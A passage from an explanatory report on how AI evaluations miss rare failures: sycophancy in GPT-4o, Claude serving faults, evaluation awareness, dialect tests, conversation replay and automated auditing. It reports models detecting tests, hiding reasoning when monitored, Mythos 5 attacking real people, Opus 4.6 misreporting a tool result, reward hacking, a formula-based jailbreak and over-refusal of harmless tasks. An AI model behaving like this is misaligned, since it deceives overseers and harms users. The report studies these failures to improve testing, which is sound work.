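The variance reflects how much individual measurements differ by chance, and a larger n reduces its effect. The bias is the gap between what the test measures on average and what the tester wants to know, and it stays the same however large n becomes. Testers missed the invented chatbot's dialect fault only because the sample was too small, so more prompts would have exposed it. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o had a bias, because it measured whether people liked the answers when the company also needed to know whether the answers were honest.

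How much people like flattery is uncertain. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

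Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) liked a chatbot made to be more sycophantic about as much as the ordinary version, or slightly less. The study suggests that companies may already have adjusted their models to the level of agreement people want. If so, training on users' ratings can make a blunt model more flattering, even though users give lower ratings to a model that flatters too much.

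*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but that ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A thumbs-up can therefore reward a model for agreeing with a user who is right, as well as for flattery. To tell the two apart, a grader has to judge whether the user's claim was sound, because the number of thumbs-ups doesn't show this, however many users take part.

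### Adding the missing measure

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to run an optional "alpha" phase before some releases for users who wanted to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

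Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores on fixed prompts that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI measured this by grading a random sample of answers for sycophancy, whereas the A/B test in April had relied on whether people liked the answers.

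OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. A model trained this way might learn to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader recognises but continue with the kinds it misses. Outside tests help to guard against this. *DelusionEval* (2026) scores several related behaviours separately, which can reveal differences that a single sycophancy score could hide. On "grand significance", GPT-4o scored 45.1 and the later GPT-5.4 scored 6.7. On "positive affirmation", the improvement was smaller, from 88.6 to 61.7.

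A new measure also covers only the failure that prompted it. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 half a year after promising a sycophancy score and a stricter launch rule, but neither would show how often a model mentions goblins.

### Searching for changes that nobody has named

Some researchers have tried to find changes without deciding beforehand what to count, by comparing two models' answers to the same prompts. This is called model diffing. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and a model summarised each group as a claim, such as "uses more tables". A grader then checked the claims on 500 other prompts.

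Researchers compared a stable and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 1,000 prompts from real conversations and discovered an undocumented change in formatting. When they checked by hand, they found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

A search for any difference will also find some that are due to chance. If a tester compared the frequency of 10,000 words at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 would appear to have changed even if none had. The check on new prompts guards against this, and *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a similar safeguard. One model typically reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. A second model receives that proposal and a new answer, and has to judge which of the two versions wrote the answer. If the proposed difference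 is real, it should make that judgement more accurate.

Model diffing can find only what appears in the answers it compares. Kempf and colleagues tried it on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The method missed this assumption because it never came up explicitly in the answers to their prompts. It did find harmful advice in another model, which appeared in 3.4% of comparisons.

A shift as broad as GPT-4o's flattery would probably be obvious in 1,000 pairs of answers. The early rise in goblin mentions would be much harder to find. At the assumed starting rate of one mention in 10,000 answers, even a 175% rise would average only about 0.3 mentions in 1,000 answers from the new model. With model diffing, testers don't have to know which word to look for, but to find a habit that rare they would still need a far larger sample, or prompts from the setting where the habit is concentrated.

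## Which conditions of real use do tests leave out?

A test can include a prompt that sometimes triggers a fault and still miss the fault, because the answer also depends on other conditions, such as which server handles the request. In August 2025, the same English question to Claude could get a normal answer from one server and an answer containing Thai characters from another.

### How conditions multiply

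A model's answer depends on the message, the settings, the conversation so far, the tools, the app and the chips the model runs on. The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before answering. These conditions also affect one another. For example, a long conversation may go to a different group of servers, and the app's version determines which earlier turns and tool results reach the model.

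Suppose a company wants to test 20 kinds of input, 4 effort levels, 3 conversation lengths, 5 sets of tools, 3 versions of its app and 3 kinds of chip. The number of combinations is:

20 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 10,800

These figures are invented, except for the three kinds of chip, which match Anthropic's. Anthropic also offers Claude through its own service, Amazon's and Google's, which would triple the total. A test of 10,000 prompts would miss at least 800 of the original 10,800 combinations. Testing each combination with fifty prompts, enough to almost certainly expose the invented chatbot's dialect fault, would take 540,000 prompts. Companies also try out changes on some of their users, and each experiment that can be on or off doubles the total, so ten experiments would turn 10,800 combinations into about 11 million.

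A combination of conditions can be rare even when each one is ordinary. Suppose 5% of requests are in a certain language, 10% use a certain effort level, 10% come from long conversations and 2% use a certain tool. If these conditions are independent, all four occur together in one request in 100,000, or 10,000 requests a day for a service that receives a billion. If speakers of that language mostly use that tool, the true share could be much higher.

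If each fault depends on only two conditions, testers do not need to try every combination, because one prompt tests many pairs at once. Pairing every kind of input with every set of tools takes at least 20 × 5 = 100 prompts, and testers can fit most of the other pairs into the same prompts by arranging them carefully. Covering every group of three conditions takes at least 400 prompts. Testers would need to repeat prompts to catch a fault that appears only sometimes, but the total is still manageable. Knowing which conditions to list is harder, and Anthropic's two public accounts of faults in Claude include several conditions that few testers would have thought of.

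### The overlapping faults of August 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic traced a month of complaints to three faults in the software that runs Claude. All of them reached users.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Fixed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, with the repair reaching Google's service by 16 September and Amazon's later |
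| Stray characters in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error sent short requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, and the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected then rose from 0.8% to a peak of 16%. On Amazon's service, the share never rose above 0.18%, so someone testing the same model there would have needed more than 500 requests, on average, to see the error once.

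The fault that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers also produced obvious syntax errors in code. It affected only Anthropic's own service when it ran on TPUs, which are chips designed by Google. Anthropic does not report what share of requests this fault or the compiler fault affected.

The compiler fault was older. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude calculates token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Two parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most probable, and occasionally that token dropped out of consideration. Engineers noticed the dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround.

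In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. The batch size is the number of requests that a chip processes together, so it can depend on how many other people are using the service. The fault also depended on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could therefore succeed and then fail a moment later, and no set of prompts, however varied, would have included these conditions.

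### Why the evaluations showed so little

Anthropic says it missed the failures partly because its evaluations were noisy. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the model normally completes 80% of them. Chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of tasks went to the wrong servers and all of them failed, the score would fall by only 0.64 points. If 16% of tasks went to the wrong servers and succeeded a tenth less often, it would fall by about 1.3 points. Both drops are smaller than the standard deviation, so neither would give an engineer reason to suspect a fault.

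Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it, a grader that checks only the finished program records a success, even though a user watching the screen would have seen the error.

The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on each service, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's change to the servers. The growing number and persistence of complaints had led it to investigate, and examples from users helped engineers separate the faults. The engineers withdrew the new code from Opus 3 only after noticing complaints that fitted the compiler fault. They could not reproduce that fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code there as well.

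### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar account of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Users had complained since early March that it was getting worse, and the company again found three causes, none of them in the trained model. Willison (2026) placed them in the "harness", the software that connects the model to the user's files and commands.

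On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, and the company judged that users would accept the loss. Many users did not accept it, yet most left the setting at medium even after Anthropic added notices that they could change it. The company reversed the decision on 7 April.

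The caching fault is a clearer case of a missed combination. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic changed this for sessions idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasoning, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

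To see this fault, a tester had to leave a session idle for an hour, then return and continue for more than one turn. A tester who checked only the first turn would have seen the deletion that the engineers intended. The change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. One changed how messages were queued on internal servers. The other changed how the app displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

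The third cause was the prompt edit of 16 April, which set word limits on Claude's messages. The edit caused damage in combination with other changes to the instructions. Anthropic identified it by removing lines one at a time and rerunning its evaluations.

The lower effort setting and the caching fault were both active from 26 March to 7 April. Users avoided the first if they had raised the effort setting and the second if they always started new sessions, so one user could be affected by both and another by neither. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and at first neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problem.

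### When the model recognises the test

Testers can match the prompt, settings and software to real use and still get a misleading result if the model changes its behavior because it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition, whether or not the model states it, is called evaluation awareness.

How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises a test. A model might misbehave in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a quarter of its tests, the measured rate is 0.75%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate is 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate.

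A model may write in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and graders can count such remarks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognized this without saying so. They used their natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal state into readable descriptions. In each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a grader check them for references to a test. They counted the model as aware in that transcript if at least one description contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

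They applied this to seven tests of safe behaviour and nine of ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, the tool indicated awareness on 26% of problems, according to Anthropic. On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the rate was 16%, although Claude never voiced any suspicion. The rate was under 1% on conversations from Anthropic's chat service with users who had agreed to let the company train on their data.

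Ordinary chat differs from a coding benchmark in subject as well as in being real, so Claude Code transcripts from inside Anthropic are a fairer comparison. The tool marked 2 of 50 of these, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions were right about the topic even though nobody was testing the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 4% as a rough level of background noise. With only 50 transcripts, a 95% Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 13%. The results for the two coding tests are above that range, but some of the ten evaluations that scored over 5% may not be distinguishable from real use.

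Because nobody can check the descriptions against what the model took the situation to be, the researchers changed the situation in ways that ought to raise or lower awareness and looked at whether the measurement changed accordingly. One check compared evaluations with real traffic. For another, they recorded how the model's activations differed between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this difference to the activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. When they rewrote test prompts to look more natural, measured awareness tended to fall.

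These checks support the direction of the measurement but not its exact size. If the tool falsely referred to a test at one token in 1,000, then with 50 chances per transcript it would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The method can also miss real awareness. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns a secret it could use for blackmail. The tool found awareness in that test less often than Claude stated it, apparently because the stated suspicion took up only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. The 26% figure therefore does not mean that Claude was 26% sure it was being tested.

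Newer models may consider far more often whether they are being tested. In a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's figure and the 26% for Opus 4.6 come from different models, tests and methods, so the difference between them does not measure a trend. A model that considers whether it is being tested in nearly every run might also conclude in many of them that the situation is real.

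### Does awareness change what a model does?

None of these percentages shows that a model would have acted differently in real use. On a programming benchmark, Claude could recognise the format of the problems and still solve them as it would for a customer. In the blackmail test, it might have refused whether or not the scenario seemed artificial. To find out, researchers would have to change the model's awareness of being tested, keep the task the same and measure its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed this awareness in their validation experiments, but they report the measured awareness, not how often the model misbehaved.

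*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on LessWrong) makes a similar complaint about the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal state review each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These scores are closer to a measure of behaviour than the autoencoder figures are, but they don't show whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. cheema considers "evaluation invariance" the more useful property, meaning that a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so recognising a test would not spoil the results.

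Some evidence suggests that models respond to being watched. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning once testers told them a monitor was present. This is a change in what the agents reveal, and they may or may not also act differently.

Models that suspect they are being tested also do not always behave better. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In this episode, the belief that everything was part of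 a test was wrong and accompanied worse behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This matters most for behaviour that training discourages. It probably matters little for a harmless fault such as a stray word, since a model has no obvious reason to hide it.

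### How far more realistic tests can help

Part of the gap between tests and real use arises because models can recognise some tests as tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the user's prompts in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four forms it was. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, but several of the differences were small enough to be chance, and some evaluations had shown little awareness to begin with. The rewriting left the system prompts unchanged, so some signs of a test may have remained. The study shows that more realistic prompts can reduce recognition, but not that the results then match behaviour in real use.

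Anthropic has made similar changes to its software checks. After the 2025 faults, it developed evaluations that more reliably tell working versions from broken ones, added a test for unexpected characters, and promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public. Such tests could have caught the routing error while it was affecting 16% of requests. They would not necessarily have caught the 2026 faults, which were in Claude Code and did not affect the underlying servers. Anthropic later promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that every change to the instructions would have to pass a broad set of evaluations for each model.

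The broader evaluations that exposed the prompt edit are good evidence that wider coverage works, even though they came after release. Reading the code may help with conditions that are hard to recreate. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the change that had introduced the caching fault, along with the surrounding code, the model found the error without anyone having to leave a session idle for an hour. Opus 4.6 missed the error. However, Anthropic already knew the change was faulty, and it does not say how many false alarms such a review would raise across thousands of sound changes.

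Replaying real conversations through a new model, as OpenAI does, preserves the users' wording and the earlier turns, including combinations that no test writer thought of. It should also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But a transcript doesn't record everything that affected the original answer, such as an hour's pause in the conversation, the app's settings or the load on the chips. Unless testers recreate those conditions too, the replay can miss failures that the user would have encountered.

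## How are test sets built to find failures in small groups of inputs?

A stratified test samples a fixed number of prompts from each group of inputs, however small the group's share of traffic. Testing 40 dialects with fifty prompts each takes 2,000 prompts. A random sample includes each group roughly in proportion to its traffic, so if a dialect appears in one prompt in 2,000, the sample would need about 100,000 prompts to include fifty from that dialect.

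The tester can still estimate the overall failure rate, provided that each group's real share of traffic is known:

overall failure rate = sum over all groups of (share of traffic × failure rate in the group)

For the invented chatbot that fails on 12% of prompts in one such dialect, the sum is again 6 failures in 100,000. The method is limited by its list of groups, because a dialect that nobody thought to include gets no prompts.

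### The same request in several kinds of English

In a paired test, the tester writes each question in several versions and compares the answers question by question. Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right in standard English and 88% in a dialect. If the two sets contained different questions, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 1.4 points, so a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. If the questions are the same, only those whose result changes affect the gap. If 40 go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the standard deviation is about 0.8 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a 2-point gap.

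In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used variants of the same requests to study non-native English. They collected about 174,000 real chatbot prompts in English and Chinese, all for writing tasks such as emails, summaries and stories. A language model then translated Chinese prompts into English at chosen levels of skill, from 1 to 4, in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). One prompt at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The resulting collection, FABLE, has 190,911 variants.

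The researchers gave 5,000 of these variants to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mistakes in the prompts barely increased spelling and grammar mistakes in the answers. But prompts with thin content, weak organisation or a narrow vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses, though this finding comes from only three models.

Less fluent prompts also got worse answers. Each step up in a prompt's content, vocabulary, grammar or mechanics was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. If these effects are additive, the gap in answer quality between the least and most fluent prompts would be roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

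Some of that gap may have little to do with English. Prompts at the lowest content level are vague by design, but the grader compared each answer with a full translation of the original request, so a model could lose points for missing something the prompt had left out. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers.

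Models did the translating, answering and most of the grading, so a test like this costs fairly little for its size. But it measures average quality, so catching a few strange replies would take another check, such as running a language-identification program on the answers. FABLE's prompts are imperfect English derived from Chinese, so they are well suited to checking for the unexpected language switches seen in early Claude Opus 4.6.

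### Making synthetic dialect realistic

Many programs that rewrite questions in a dialect, including the one used in the audit of Amazon's Rufus, take their rules from eWAVE, a database of 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties of English.

For *DialectLLM* (2026), Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues recruited native speakers, expert linguists where possible, to rate how common each feature is in nine national varieties of English. Their ratings agreed with eWAVE's only 34% of the time. An earlier method based on eWAVE had produced "Thou have any tips" as Irish English, which the Irish annotators considered archaic. Because eWAVE covers grammar but not vocabulary or spelling, the earlier method had also kept "linen closet", which the new method changed to "hot press".

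Bad rules can also change what a question means. One model-written example of a tense rule accidentally dropped the word "yesterday". A model that followed the example deleted other expressions of time, turning "It rained on Monday" into "It has rained". In a paired test, a wrong answer to such a question would look like a dialect failure even though the question had lost information.

Oh and colleagues used the speakers' ratings to decide how often to apply each feature. A feature rated as common but not obligatory had a 60% chance of being selected for a conversation, and a very rare one had a 30% chance. A language model then made the grammatical changes one at a time, because models tended to drift back to standard American grammar. Annotators found the results more natural than those of earlier methods in 98.8% of comparisons.

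That preference shows how poor the earlier text was, but not how closely the new text matches real writing. In a more informative test, training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the new conversations raised its accuracy at recognising dialects in real English texts from 38.9% to 58.3%.

Depending on the dialect, the native speakers also judged that models should avoid up to 90% of eWAVE's grammatical features in their own replies. So a grader should not expect a model to copy a user's grammar. Collecting these judgements is the most demanding part of the method because each new dialect needs its own speakers.

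### Asking again and asking differently

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models answer when a question is repeated or reworded. They wrote tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They kept a task only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed details such as names or layout but required the same reasoning. After human checks, 136 families of four prompts remained, and 18 models answered every prompt six times.

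If c of the six answers to a prompt are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is:

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A model with five correct answers out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but the chance that four answers chosen at random from those six are all correct is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

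| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its score would have fallen to about 70% over 16 answers. It stayed at 92.4% because the model nearly always failed the same few prompts, so rewording a question would reveal more than repeating it.

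The other leading models' results also depended heavily on wording. Each of the top 12 models failed on only one of the four prompts in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed at all. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt. That prompt produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11.

Some of the failures were refusals. Safety systems blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers. The blocked answers were concentrated in a few families of harmless tasks, much as Fable 5's classifier had blocked a few everyday Iraqi words. Without these refusals, the model would have scored 67.4% on the stricter measure.

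Human checking accounts for much of the cost. People solved each original task four times, and reviewers then discarded 115 of the 251 families that had passed, for reasons such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers. Even in the final set, individual people got the original tasks right only 90.8% of the time. Because Kelly and colleagues selected tasks that models had already failed, the scores do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

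### Rerunning real conversations

In December 2025, Williams and colleagues published an early version of OpenAI's method for rerunning conversations, which they called "production evaluations". They published a fuller study in June 2026 and now call the method deployment simulation. They draw the conversations at random from recent ChatGPT traffic.

Before the new model answers, software removes account identifiers and other identifying information. The researchers use only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They leave out temporary chats, business accounts, API requests and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but a fault concentrated in one of the excluded groups would not appear in the test.

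An automated audit then searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. After release, the same graders examine real traffic to check the forecasts. The 2026 study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while a test made of prompts that had caused earlier failures predicted 7.

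OpenAI reports that the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the real rate was about 21 times the predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts for the 20 behaviours were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find the source of the errors. Much of the error remained, so most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the real service rather than changes in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the test system had matched the service perfectly.

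Tools such as web search and file editing are especially hard to reproduce because the files and websites have changed since the original conversation. In a separate study of programming work by OpenAI's staff, another model imitated the tools, and a third model tried to distinguish the reruns from the real work. The third model mistook the rerun for the real work 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, meaning it could no longer tell them apart, when the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool results.

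Once the software exists, most of the cost is computing, but the data are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead reran about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In the main study, estimates from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large on behaviours connected with tools and long tasks as on other behaviours.

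Small groups also remain rare in a random sample of traffic. In 300,000 conversations, the invented dialect would appear about 150 times and cause about 18 failures. That is enough to find the fault if a grader looks for it, but a group a hundred times rarer would probably cause none. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, as in a stratified test.

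### Models that search for failures

An automated auditor is a language model that tries to make another model, the target, misbehave. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, starts with a seed instruction that describes what to investigate. The auditor invents a situation and simulates both the user and the results of any tools the target uses. It adapts to each reply and can normally rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript. Petri 2.0 came with 181 seed instructions, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026).

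For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a larger internal version with about 770 seeds, which its researchers had spent many days writing. The auditor ran about 2,400 investigations. In one, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 claimed that the tool had returned 491.

Anthropic also ran a more open-ended search. Twenty auditors worked at once, a model read their findings and proposed twenty new directions, and the cycle repeated about fifty times. The search found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for instructions to make controlled drugs but occasionally complied when the request used a molecular formula or the format of an advanced exam question.

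Anthropic writes that its main audit is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures" because it made only about 100,000 queries. The audit can also provoke a failure without scoring it. For example, the judge's measures included sycophancy, sabotage and excessive refusal, but none covered replies in the wrong language.

Invented situations can also contain contradictions or signs that they are tests. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore has the auditor continue from a real programming session.

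### Why a search does not measure frequency

Suppose an auditor discovers the invented chatbot's dialect fault, writes only in that dialect, and rewinds the conversation to try again if the chatbot doesn't fail. With one try per investigation, the auditor would report a failure in 12% of investigations. With up to ten tries, it would report a failure in 72%, since 1 − 0.88^10 is about 0.72. The chatbot's failure rate in real traffic is 6 in 100,000 in both cases.

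In a stratified test, the tester chooses how many prompts to take from each group and can correct for that choice when estimating the overall failure rate. The same correction usually isn't possible for an auditor, because it chooses each message in response to the last one and nobody knows how often real users would send the same messages. The better the auditor is at finding failures, the further the failure rate it measures will be from the rate in ordinary use.

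Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) showed in *Audit tools of the trade* how much a Petri score can depend on the auditor's instructions, even when the target stays the same. They scored reward hacking, here meaning improper workarounds on impossible programming tasks, from 1 to 10. For one combination of auditor and target, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor received transcripts of the target taking a related test. Giving the auditor only a summary of that test produced most of the increase. For another combination, providing a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3.

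Such scores may still be useful for comparing models under identical conditions. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often a judge found misbehaviour in their WildChat answers, and the order almost matched a published ranking from Petri, with a correlation of 0.97. The rankings may agree because both methods measure a general tendency to behave safely. Alternatively, common faults such as invented facts may largely determine Petri's overall scores too. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence of how the models compare on the rare, serious failures that Petri was designed to find.

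### When the grader is wrong

All these methods depend on a grader. Suppose it flags a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers. If the true failure rate is r, the measured rate is:

s × r + f × (1 − r)

With s at 80% and f at 5%, a group that never fails appears to fail 5% of the time, and a group that fails 12% of the time appears to fail 14% of the time, so a real gap of 12 points looks like 9. Grading errors make a gap look smaller when they are equally common in both groups, but they can create a gap when their rates differ. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of good answers to standard English and 5% of good answers to a dialect, the measured failure rates will differ by 3 points even if the model treats both groups alike.

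Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by showing their grader a fluent translation of each request instead of the faulty English. They also compared the grader's scores for 100 answers with two people's scores and found a correlation of 0.55. Averaging over thousands of answers mostly cancels random errors of that size, but not a consistent preference for a certain style.

A second grader can reveal some of the first grader's mistakes. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures recorded by their main grader, and it flagged only about 3% of them as possibly correct. That review could not find wrong answers that had passed. To estimate both s and f, people have to check a sample of the passed answers as well as the failed ones.

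Two graders may also share a bias. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with another OpenAI model as the judge and got almost the same ranking, but this does little to rule out favouritism.

### False alarms among thousands of groups

A large stratified test can compare thousands of combinations of dialect, topic and setting, and some will look bad by chance. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts in each of 2,000 groups. Across 1,999 of them, the grader flags 1% of answers, mostly by mistake. In the remaining group, it flags 12%.

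If the tester investigates every group with at least three flagged answers, the faulty group has a 95% chance of being included, but about 28 ordinary groups will be included too. Each ordinary group has only a 1.4% chance of reaching three flagged answers, so three would seem like convincing evidence of a fault if the tester had looked at just one group.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 2,000 groups, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 40,000 tries. A group then needs six flagged answers to meet the threshold, which almost eliminates false alarms but lowers the chance of catching the faulty group to 56%.

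Slater and colleagues used Holm's method, which is slightly less strict. It ranks the results from least to most likely under chance and compares the first with 5% ÷ 2,000, the next with 5% ÷ 1,999, and so on, stopping at the first result that doesn't meet its threshold. Zhou and colleagues instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. That suits a search for leads, where a few false alarms do less harm than a missed fault.

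The same correction applies to claims that a test has found nothing. Williams and colleagues wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred above a certain rate in GPT-5.4's traffic. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, which left a 0.5% chance of missing each one, and assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 sampled answers, the lowest rate they could cover was about 2.9 in 100,000, or 20 expected cases in the sample.

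A tester can often avoid choosing between false alarms and missed faults by testing twice. In the example, the lenient rule leaves about 29 groups to investigate. Testing each with 200 new prompts would add 5,800 prompts to the original 100,000. An ordinary group should then produce about 2 flagged answers and the faulty one about 24, so random variation would almost never make them look alike. The prompts must be new because the groups were selected for their bad results on the old ones.

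## Can a small test forecast what a much larger deployment will produce?

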